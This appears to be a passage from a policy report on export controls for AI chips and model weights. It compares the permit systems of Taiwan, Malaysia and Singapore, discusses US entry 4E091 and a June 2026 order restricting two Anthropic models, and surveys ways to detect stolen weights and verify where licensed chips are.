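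This may explain the charges in the main Taiwanese case. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery over servers sent to China, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. United Daily News's *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告* adds a securities-law charge against three people accused of stripping a distributor's assets. Neither report mentions a charge under the Foreign Trade Act. The prosecutors stressed that the internal policies of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro restrict who may receive the servers. On the prosecutors' account, the accused employees wronged their employers by getting round company policy. The companies have these policies because of US law, but a court could convict the employees without deciding whether anyone broke that law.

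Officials made a similar distinction when the first arrests became public in May 2026. The International Trade Administration told companies to obey the export controls of Taiwan and of "major countries", according to United Daily News's *3台人走私輝達高階AI晶片伺服器到大陸遭基檢聲押 經濟部說話了*. It described the US chip controls as extraterritorial rules that Washington imposes on foreign companies. It warned that false export papers may amount to forgery in Taiwan and that other countries may sanction violators. Breaking US chip controls is therefore not in itself a crime in Taiwan, though it is a business risk.

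### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Strategic Trade Act, requires a permit to export, tranship or bring in transit any item on a list that the trade minister publishes. The requirement covers goods in transit even if they never leave the ship. Each permit application must include an end-use statement. The minister can also name "restricted" end users, who may receive goods only under a special permit, and "prohibited" end users, who may not receive any. The Strategic Trade Controller runs the system from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), though other agencies license certain items, such as nuclear materials.

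Malaysia also takes its list from elsewhere. In a guide to the act, MITI explains that the list reflects the items controlled under the global export-control regimes and Resolution 1540. MITI's index, *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, links to a version that includes amendments up to June 2025. The Wassenaar list seems to have no agreed entry for AI chips, so a list built this way probably doesn't have one either.

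Malaysia instead brought the chips under its catch-all rule, Section 12 of the act. The rule covers "unlisted items" that may serve a restricted activity, meaning work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. Anyone who knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item will or may serve such an activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. The authorities then decide whether the export may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

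MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applied this procedure to advanced AI chips from 14 July 2025. It covers export, transhipment and transit. Permit applicants must supply the re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification of the product. As in Taiwan, the local application file therefore includes a US licensing decision.

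The technical definitions follow the US ones closely. The directive's code 3U090 corresponds to the US entry 3A090 and uses the same formula for TPP. It covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and less powerful data-centre chips if their performance density is high enough. The 4,800 threshold is stricter than the EU's 6,000. A second code, 4U090, covers computers that contain such chips, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by shipping whole servers.

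Malaysia's directive defines the chips by performance and does not mention the United States, although the ministry's announcement referred to chips "of US origin", as Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reported. A Chinese or European chip with the same performance would fall under the same codes, but its exporter might have no foreign re-export licence to show.

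The directive's link to weapons is a harder problem, because an exporter has to notify the ministry only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a restricted activity. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* goes further and tells companies to submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical specification or they can't tell whether it does. On the form, companies give the number of chips, the end user's name and address, whether the end user is a military body, the planned route and the final destination. Officials then reply by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit.

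Suppose a trader in Penang sends 64 H100s to a Shanghai company that makes chatbots for online shops. The guideline requires the trader to file a form. But it cites section 12(1) of the act as the offence for failing to comply, and that section depends on what the trader knew or had reason to believe about weapons. A trader who can show that the customer has nothing to do with weapons might have a defence. The ministry could answer that the act lets the Controller issue directives on export screening, and that "restricted activity" includes dealings with people engaged in weapons work, which might describe a large Chinese technology company with military customers. Until a court decides, it is uncertain whether Malaysia's rule covers the ordinary commercial diversion that most worries US officials.

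The maximum penalties are heavy. According to the guideline, a person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are half as high for offences committed without intent or knowledge. Since June 2022, officials have been able to settle some offences for a payment instead of going to court, if the public prosecutor agrees. Slides published by Singapore Customs (2022) list export without a permit among these offences when it involves no intent or knowledge. A settlement saves time, but it could leave outsiders with fewer records to read than a trial would.

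The act also provides for a public register of permit holders and registered brokers, on conditions that the Controller sets. The register could show that a company has a permit, but the act does not require it to list quantities, customers or refusals. Malaysia has also notified its licensing system to the World Trade Organization. The WTO notification, *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023), describes the law and the responsible ministry. Both sources help establish whether a law is in place, but a reader could not use them to check how officials decide or where the chips are.

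### What Malaysia knows about chips that arrive

In early 2025, Malaysia's then trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to "monitor every shipment that comes to Malaysia when it involves NVIDIA chips", according to Mondaq. The July directive instead required a permit for chips leaving or passing through the country, and did not cover chips that arrive and stay.

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its regulations do not require data centres to identify their end users, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported in November 2026. Industry sources told the newspaper that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia collects some customer information from its cloud partners and caps their Chinese business at 49% of services, but it sets these terms as a private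 company and does not have to share the information with the Malaysian government.

The directive also does not apply to sales inside Malaysia. If a data-centre company in Johor sells 500 chips to a warehouse in Selangor, neither company needs a permit, because the chips have not left the country. US law treats such a sale as an in-country transfer, but Malaysian officials do not enforce US law, and American officials may hear about the sale only if somebody reports it.

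Under the act, Malaysian officers can enter and search any premises, demand records, access computer data and seize goods, but they have no list of places to look. The act requires only permit holders and registered brokers to keep records, so a company that imports chips and never applies to export them has no register to show.

The government began to address this in November 2026, when the US controls on data centres and on the five countries were imminent. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on 12 November that a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they import. He later limited the plan in a written reply to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes him as saying the duty "will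 only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls".

Malaysia intends to adopt the scope of the American rule but not its restrictions. Operators would report the chips they have, but Malaysia would not forbid them to rent those chips to Chinese customers. If the law applies only to GPUs in the literal sense, it will miss other AI accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units, which the 2025 directive covers by name.

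The Digital Ministry is drafting the data-centre bill and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027. But existing data centres above the US threshold must get their American licences by 17 February 2027, so Washington will probably decide many applications before Malaysian law requires disclosure. In his reply to The Star, Johari also admitted that the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China.

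On 1 December he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips, so that the ministry and customs could add them to a registry and watch whether the equipment later went elsewhere.

The admission is surprising because importers in every country file customs declarations. The reason is probably that tariff codes group AI servers with many other computers, so the declarations name thousands of importers without showing which bought controlled chips. The minister was also asking for help, which gave him a reason to stress what his officials lacked. Even so, his statement means the export-permit system had run for more than 16 months without a list of the companies that might need permits.

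### Singapore's position

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act has the same basic parts as the other two systems. It requires a permit to export goods on a control list, and in some cases to tranship them or carry them in transit. The list draws on the supplier arrangements' own lists, though Singapore belongs to none of the arrangements. A catch-all provision covers unlisted goods connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or with missiles to deliver them. Singapore Customs issues the permits, and breaches can lead to fines and imprisonment.

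Like Malaysia's, this catch-all control concerns goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. It gives officials clear power over a chip bound for a missile laboratory but much less over one bound for a company that trains language models. For chips going to such companies, the government has relied mainly on laws against dishonesty.

Singapore set out this approach after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful language model in January 2025 and American politicians alleged that restricted Nvidia chips had reached it through Singapore. Mondaq summarises the official statements. On 1 February, the trade ministry said it expected US companies such as Nvidia to comply with US export controls and Singapore's laws. On 18 February, the second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Singapore would act against a company that used "deceptive or dishonest practices"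 to evade controls that applied to it. He added that Customs would help its foreign counterparts as far as Singapore's law permitted.

Nine days later prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The men allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and may have been going elsewhere. As in Keelung, the alleged crime was a lie about the goods. If a company truthfully tells its supplier and customs that it will send unlisted AI servers to China, and nothing connects the servers with weapons, it appears to commit no offence in Singapore, even if it breaks US law. In practice a supplier who heard such a plan would refuse to sell, so a smuggler has to lie at some point, and Singapore's police can then act on the lie.

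In April 2025, the trade ministry and Singapore Customs also issued a joint notice advising companies to screen their customers and end users and to take legal advice on controlled technology. The notice stated that Singapore does not condone businesses that use their association with the country to get round other countries' export controls. It encourages companies to comply with foreign law but does not require it.

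Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that "we do not enforce America's export controls", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The United States had moved to blacklist the Singapore-based computing company Megaspeed a day earlier. Wong added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade the controls, and that his government was working with the Americans on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement".

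Both governments may accept this division of work, in which Singapore punishes false declarations under its own law and the United States punishes breaches of US law using information from Singapore. Wong did not say how the mechanism would operate. If US officials could question a company's staff in Singapore or inspect its servers, the arrangement would matter much more than if they only received copies of customs forms.

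Wong also conceded that Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up. His government had asked the United States for some, and "not all of it was forthcoming". Tracking chips is particularly difficult for a trading hub, because a company in Singapore can buy chips that travel directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. Singapore's customs officers would then never see the goods, although the buyer and the contract are both in Singapore.

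### The UAE, Israel, India, China and Pakistan

The UAE licenses sensitive goods under a 2021 federal decree-law on non-proliferation, through an office that also handles UN sanctions. For AI chips, this law matters less at present than the US list of approved recipients, because an Emirati company that wants the best chips needs US approval first. In Israel, the defence ministry licenses military goods, and dual-use goods for military users, while the economy ministry licenses dual-use goods for civilian users. Both ministries use the Wassenaar lists.

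India's Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses exports of dual-use items on a national list called SCOMET (special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies). In July 2025 the directorate issued guidance on internal compliance programmes for exporters of dual-use goods and asked industry for comments on a draft, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025). The step resembles Taiwan's and Malaysia's reliance on companies to check themselves.

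China has had a general Export Control Law since December 2020, and its commerce ministry licenses dual-use goods. But the law governs exports, and China is the destination for the chips discussed here. The government has no reason to use its licensing system to enforce American limits that it rejects, so US officials can expect little help from Chinese permit records in tracing an H200 after it reaches Shenzhen. Pakistan's 2004 export-control act covers goods related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and a division of its foreign ministry runs the licensing.

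### A permit to leave depends on a record of arrival

The same gap weakens all the systems that host foreign chips. A government can license chip exports only if it knows how many chips were imported. Suppose that 10,000 controlled chips enter a country in a year and officials issue export permits for 500 of them. Inspectors should then be able to find 9,500. If they count 9,000, 500 chips are missing. Without the import figure, officials can't tell whether a count of 9,000 means that any are missing. They also can't tell whether an empty permit file means that no chips left or that every chip that left was smuggled.

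A permit system that covers only exports mostly gathers information from people who intend to comply. They submit the form 30 days ahead and name the customer, while smugglers label the servers as something else, and customs officers have to pick that shipment out of ordinary cargo. Officers have a better chance of finding it if they know that a company bought 2,000 controlled chips last spring and has no data centre to put them in. MITI's guideline lists a similar warning sign, an unusually high number of chips for a data centre without a clear purpose, but only a list of importers would let officials look for it before a shipment reaches the port.

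Taiwan's regulations let it track arrivals without a general import ban. An importer can apply for an International Import Certificate, which records the goods and their intended use and which the foreign supplier can show to its own government. Customs can then confirm delivery. After that, the importer may not change the declared use or user without permission from the Taiwanese authorities and documents from either the original exporter or its government. Unlike Malaysia's directive, these rules also cover domestic resale, and they require the importer to pass the conditions on to the buyer in writing.

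The certificates would be most useful if every shipment of AI chips had one. But the regulations describe how an importer applies for a certificate and do not require every importer to get one. They also cover only imports, and a large share of the chips in Taiwan are made there. For those chips, the production and sales records of chip and server makers would serve as the equivalent of import records.

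The United States already has much of the information that Malaysia and Singapore lack. BIS receives the licence applications for chips going to both countries, and suppliers' monthly reports on recipients with American parent companies. The first of these reports were due on the day that Johari addressed parliament. Malaysia and Singapore could send officers to visit data centres, but they will not have this information unless BIS shares it. The United States needs permission to make such visits itself.

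BIS may hesitate to share the reports because they contain commercial secrets and because a corrupt or careless host agency might warn a company under investigation. Sharing only company names and chip quantities would expose fewer secrets and still let a host government compare the purchases with its own export permits. US data would still leave gaps. Chips already in Malaysia before the November rule may have arrived without any US licence, and smuggled chips appear in US records under a false destination, if at all.

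### Why host states keep their own rules

Host states could solve part of the problem by adopting US chip rules as their own law. None of the three has done so, and they have stronger reasons than reluctance to offend Chinese customers.

Enforcing foreign export controls raises a sovereignty problem, because a state uses its own police to carry out another government's policy and may have to punish its own companies for trade that its legislature never forbade. Under Wong's formula, Singapore avoids this by acting only on breaches of Singaporean law. Copying American rules also poses a practical problem because they change quickly. A host state that had copied the AI Diffusion Rule would have bound its companies to a rule that the United States never enforced. Attaching the US licence to a local application, as Taiwan and Malaysia do, avoids this problem because the local rule stays the same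 when the American decision changes.

Under this compromise, local officials need a way to tell whether the US licence is genuine and whether the shipment needed one. If they accept whatever paper the exporter supplies, the requirement will stop careless companies but not forgers. A quick inquiry to BIS would settle most cases, but that again depends on cooperation between the two governments.

Trade is another reason. Data centres made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investments Malaysia approved between January and September 2026. In November, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim answered questions about diversion by calling Malaysia "a trading nation" that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules. Singapore depends on goods passing through quickly, so requiring a permit for every shipment of computers would delay much lawful trade to catch a few servers.

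But weak controls can also damage trade. In November, while Malaysia waited for the US rule, bankers told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for new data-centre projects had stopped, with delays of up to six months expected. One investment banker said that no lender would finance a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, argued that stricter oversight could make Malaysia a more secure place to invest. His argument is plausible because BIS considers a host country's own export controls. However, by tightening its controls, Malaysia would give up some Chinese business now for American approvals that might not come.

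Pressure from Washington has already changed Malaysian policy. The July 2025 directive came a week after President Trump announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, and Evertiq described growing US demands that Malaysia stem the flow of chips to China. The timing does not prove that the tariff caused the directive, but it suggests that a government can reject the principle of enforcing US law and still adopt a domestic rule that serves much the same purpose.

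The governments know so little because of commercial confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Star that operators had never had to disclose customer data and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators also lack full information themselves. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, while its tenants own the servers and may rent them to others, so the operator knows who its tenants are but may not know who uses the chips.

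Malaysia's disclosure law would have to cover data centre tenants as well as building owners, because a statutory duty can override a confidentiality clause but cannot make an operator disclose information it never had. Tan recommended a secure and confidential channel so that officials could identify the affected data centres without revealing their customers to competitors. Companies would probably answer more honestly through such a channel than in a public register, but outsiders would have to rely on the ministry's account of the answers.

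## Licensing model weights

Someone can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing chips from a data centre leaves empty slots. The copied weights work just as well as the original. Export law has long covered other things that can be copied, such as software and engineering drawings, so it has rules about when a transfer counts as an export, but it is much harder to find out whether a transfer took place.

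### When a file counts as an export

US export law covers software and "technology" as well as goods. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A jet engine blueprint easily fits that definition, but weights are harder to classify. A computer uses them to run a program, which makes them look like software, but they also hold the results of training, which a rival could not easily reproduce. In January 2025, BIS treated them as technology and gave them the code 4E091, where "E" stands for technology ("D" stands for software).

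Whether weights count as technology or object code matters when a company shares them with foreign nationals inside the United States. The regulations treat a release of technology or source code to such a person as a "deemed export" to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. If weights are technology, a San Francisco company that gives a copy of its weights to a Chinese engineer on a work visa has exported them to China, but if they are object code, it has not. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a 2026 dispute over two AI models, concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

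Uploading model weights to a server in Dublin is an export, and so is carrying them abroad on a drive. The regulations exempt some end-to-end encrypted transfers, as long as nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A company can therefore keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without this counting as an export, but giving a foreigner the decryption key may need the same permission as giving them the weights.

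Most customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt over the internet and get back an answer that the developer's computers produced. BIS's old advice on cloud services implied that this was not an export.

### Why openly released models are free

The regulations do not apply to published technology and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Many developers release weights for anyone to download, so the controls do not cover these "open-weight" models. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the 2025 entry kept this exemption.

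Under that entry, a developer would have needed a licence to send its best weights to a single firm in Vietnam, but not to post them online. The exemption for published weights protects free access to information, and a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve little. That is a good reason to leave existing open models alone, but a weaker reason to let a developer publish a dangerous new one, because its weights can still be controlled before publication.

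The scope of the exemption may also be unclear. Some developers release open weights under terms that limit redistribution or exclude certain users, and a strict official could argue that such weights don't circulate freely enough to qualify. Conversely, the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic, a US developer, had a plausible claim to the exemption for a model that the public could use only through the company's servers. This seems doubtful for the weights themselves, because giving the public access to a model doesn't publish its weights.

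### The rise and fall of entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the only dedicated control on weights. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any country. Officials were to consider the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had accepted. A licence exception allowed some transfers by companies from the United States and certain allies if they met security conditions.

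The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. Only a few developers could afford to train on that scale. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

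According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the entry to certain foreign-made weights through a new foreign direct product rule, and gave US cloud companies a warning sign to watch for. BIS was concerned that a foreign company's US subsidiary might rent computers in the United States, train a model there and send the weights home. In the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, it warned that weights might leave without a licence "due to their digital nature", and that a cloud company that had helped train the model could share the blame. It told such companies to ask customers whether they planned to export the model.

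An inspector could not have told from a model's weight file whether it needed a licence. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (a learned number) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). By that estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 45 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold, but the resulting file is the same size. Officials would need the developer's training records to check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

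Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies making their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the announcement was itself legally a rule.

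BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's earlier regulatory agenda had described the planned rule as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception, as Holland & Knight explain. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no record from which to judge how well the control on weights would have worked.

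### Was the control worth having?

BIS justified the control by arguing that a model's design is often public or can be reverse engineered, while training a new set of weights may be much harder and needs large clusters of chips. If a government restricts chips but not finished weights, its rivals can skip the training by acquiring the weights. BIS also argued that storing weights abroad always adds some risk of theft or diversion, even with a trusted company in an allied country.

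The Trump administration said it dropped the whole rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that Kessler also wanted to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. These objections apply more obviously to the chip limits than to the limits on weights, because few companies owned models above the threshold, and they already had commercial reasons not to hand them out. The limits on weights still carried some burden, because US developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, as BIS itself had noted.

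A more basic objection, that thieves don't apply for licences, is true but overlooks the security conditions. Anyone who breaks into a developer's network is already committing a crime, and an export offence adds little deterrence if the thief works for a foreign state. But a developer that wanted to keep its weights in a foreign data centre would have had to protect them there, and that protection makes theft harder even if US law doesn't deter the thief.

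The exemption for models weaker than the best open one would also have eroded the control. If a Chinese developer had released a stronger open model, US officials would have lost control over every closed model it surpassed. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid restricting what rivals already have, but the control's scope would have depended partly on foreign developers. The entry also did nothing about distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The security conditions were probably the most valuable part of 4E091, and its removal ended them along with the licence requirement.

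### The June 2026 order against two named models

On 12 June 2026, a year after it stopped enforcing 4E091, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

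Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit the model's use for hacking. It called the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

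The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. BIS had often sent such letters to chip firms about exports to China. This time the Commerce Department cited both its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports for military intelligence. That rule applies to specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

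Answering a foreigner's prompt is unlikely to count as an export. The user never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Officials could argue that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reverse engineer object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they help someone develop a controlled item, though the order was about the models, not particular answers. In Lawfare, he called the legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one.

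A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. That removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. But *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals.

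The order showed that Anthropic could stop serving its models in a single evening because the weights were on computers it controlled. Any customer could confirm that the models had stopped. A developer that has sold someone a copy of the weights cannot shut that copy down in the same way.

### What the law covers in December 2026

Closed weights without a list entry generally fall into a residual US category called EAR99. Exporters can send such items to most places without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations, to certain blacklisted parties or for forbidden uses such as developing nuclear or chemical weapons. The military-intelligence rule can also apply to any item under the regulations. A US developer that sells its closed weights to an ordinary retailer in Shanghai therefore appears to need no licence, although it would need one to send the retailer a server containing B300 chips.

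The November rule does affect some models indirectly, by limiting chips for data centres whose customers supply models to companies from restricted countries. The government can also send another "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggest a more public alternative, a temporary category called 0Y521, under which BIS could publish technical criteria for worrying models before it writes a permanent entry. Developers could then tell in advance whether they needed a licence.

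The EU, the UK, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Israel do not appear to list model weights as a separate item. Their dual-use lists largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's, which seems to have no such entry. Its technology entries cover information needed to make or use other listed items, and a general-purpose model is not usually a listed item. The closest existing entries may be those for tools that control or deliver "intrusion software", but they cover only tools specially designed for that purpose. A general-purpose model that can write exploits probably doesn't meet that test.

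These governments are therefore more likely to control weights through catch-all rules. EU and UK law can require a licence for unlisted software or technology if it may help to build weapons of mass destruction or serve certain military uses in embargoed countries. India and Singapore also have rules aimed at weapons of mass destruction, though Singapore's would be as weak against commercial transfers of weights as they are against those of chips. Taiwan's law refers to strategic "goods", so it is less certain to cover the download of an unlisted model. The Wassenaar lists exempt technology and software in the public domain, so governments that follow them generally do not control open weights.

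China comes closest to a dedicated control. Alongside its dual-use law, it has a catalogue of technologies that need permission to leave the country, and in 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The catalogue describes fields of technology and sets no training threshold, so Chinese officials largely decide whether a given set of weights falls under it. Chinese developers have released the weights of strong models openly, which suggests that the authorities have not used the catalogue to stop such releases in general.

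### Why the usual checks fail

Anyone can check whether export laws name model weights, and most do not. Official decisions are harder to check, because outsiders can't assess a pattern of decisions if the government makes them in private letters to single companies. Six days after the June order, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about it. They relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe its legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Bloomberg had printed the order by then, but only because it had obtained a copy.

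The hardest question is whether the weights stay with the licensed user, because the ordinary tools of export control depend on physical objects. Downloads don't require customs declarations, and network companies can't read the encrypted traffic they carry. A serial number identifies a single chip, but a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, is the same for every perfect copy and changes if one number in the file is changed.

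Site visits also cannot rule out other copies. An inspector who goes to a licensed data centre and finds the weights on the right server has confirmed only that one copy is there. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. It would fit on a drive the size of a phone, or cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 minutes. To look for other copies, the inspector would have to search every drive ever connected to the server, and even that would miss a copy already abroad.

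### What evidence could replace them

The obvious substitute is an access log, in which the computers that store the weights record who opened the file, when, from which machine and how much data they read. An auditor can compare these records with staff lists and approved jobs. If an engineer read all 800 gigabytes at 3 a.m. when no training or maintenance was under way, someone has to explain why. But an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to edit the log. The records are more reliable if the system immediately sends them to a separate organisation whose systems the administrator can't access.

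Capping a data centre's outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a data centre sends customers 35 gigabytes of answers a day and its operator caps all outgoing traffic at 50. A thief using the remaining 15 gigabytes a day would need about 53 days to take an 800-gigabyte file, compared with 11 minutes without the cap. If the thief shrank the file to 200 gigabytes by storing each number less precisely, the theft would still take 13 days. This gives the operator time to notice, provided that the cap covers every connection and nobody carries the weights out on a drive.

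A security audit can test whether such measures work. Auditors can examine who has access, search for unmonitored connections and try to remove a harmless file the size of the model weights without triggering an alarm. A government could make these tests a condition of a licence, and a foreign government might accept the results if it helped choose the auditors. The results apply only to the system as it was during the audit, so a company would have to repeat the audit whenever it made significant changes.

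The most demanding option is to keep weights encrypted except inside hardware that can prove what software it is running. The licence holder would receive an encrypted file, and the developer would release the key only to machines that passed this check, called attestation. Much of the inspector's work would then shift from finding every copy to checking who has the keys. But the developer held the weights in usable form before encrypting them, and the hardware cannot show whether anyone kept a copy from that period. The method also depends on the security of the chipmaker's signing keys and on the hardware resisting attack by a thief who has physical possession of it.

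### What a clean record is worth

Inspectors can look for missing chips by comparing a count with a record of arrivals. They can't detect stolen weights this way, because a theft doesn't reduce the number of authorised copies. All the evidence described above is limited to the places and channels that someone has chosen to watch, so a year of logs without a suspicious entry doesn't rule out a theft by someone skilled enough to evade the company's monitoring.

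The clean record is more reassuring if the monitoring would catch most thefts. Suppose an official initially sees a 10% chance that a copy of the weights has been stolen. If the monitoring detects 60% of thefts, a clean year should lower that estimate to about 4%. If it detects 95%, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%. Auditors can estimate the detection rate for known methods by staging test thefts. Nobody can measure the rate for a foreign intelligence service's methods, because undetected thefts don't appear in the figures.

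It is easier to prove that a model's weights have leaked than to prove that they haven't. If a suspicious model appears on the market, the original developer can compare the model's answers with those of its own, or compare the files if it can get them. The developer could also make different tiny, harmless changes to each licensed copy, so that a leaked file would identify the customer who received it. Further training might blur these marks, and they help only if someone finds the stolen model. The developer has nothing to compare if a military laboratory runs its copy on an isolated network.

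## Ways to check that licensed chips are where they should be

Inspectors can detect missing chips by counting them, which does not work for model weights. But the chips are in private buildings abroad. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods they believe BIS, exporters or outside auditors could start using within about a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably each method would detect three kinds of offender: a buyer linked to a foreign state, a company that buys through shell companies, and a broker set up to divert chips. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated offender could evade it, and "low" means an offender with moderate resources could. The ratings are their own judgement and are not based on tests.

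The paper also predates the November 2026 rule and describes remote access to chips as largely unregulated. For record-keeping, it cites the duties of data centres that held a special US authorisation for trusted end users, which, according to Holland & Knight, the rule removed.

The table lists each method's ratings and the parties that must agree to it. The last column shows which question the method helps to answer: whether the law is in place (1), whether the licensing office's decisions follow it (2), or whether the goods stay with the licensed user (3).

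| Method | Rating | Who must agree | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Exporter, and foreign resellers for later sales | 3, partly 2 |
| Site inspection | High | Data centre, and the host state if the inspectors are US officials | 3 |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Data centre | 3 |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Data centre | 3 |
| Short-notice return | High | Chip owner, and probably the host state | 3 |
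| Signal delay | High | Chipmaker and data centre | 3 |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Exporter and customer | 3, mostly before the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Exporter | 3, indirectly |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Customer | 3 |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Data centre | 3 |

None of the methods helps with the first question. Only document tracing helps with the second, because a reviewer who sees the licence for a shipment can compare it with the published policy. But a sample of shipped chips covers only approved applications, so reviewers can use it to find licences that officials should have refused, but not to check the applications that officials turned down.

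CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a stricter test. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that he and two colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five types of method they considered, only physical inspection and signal delay met all four criteria.

### Tracing documents

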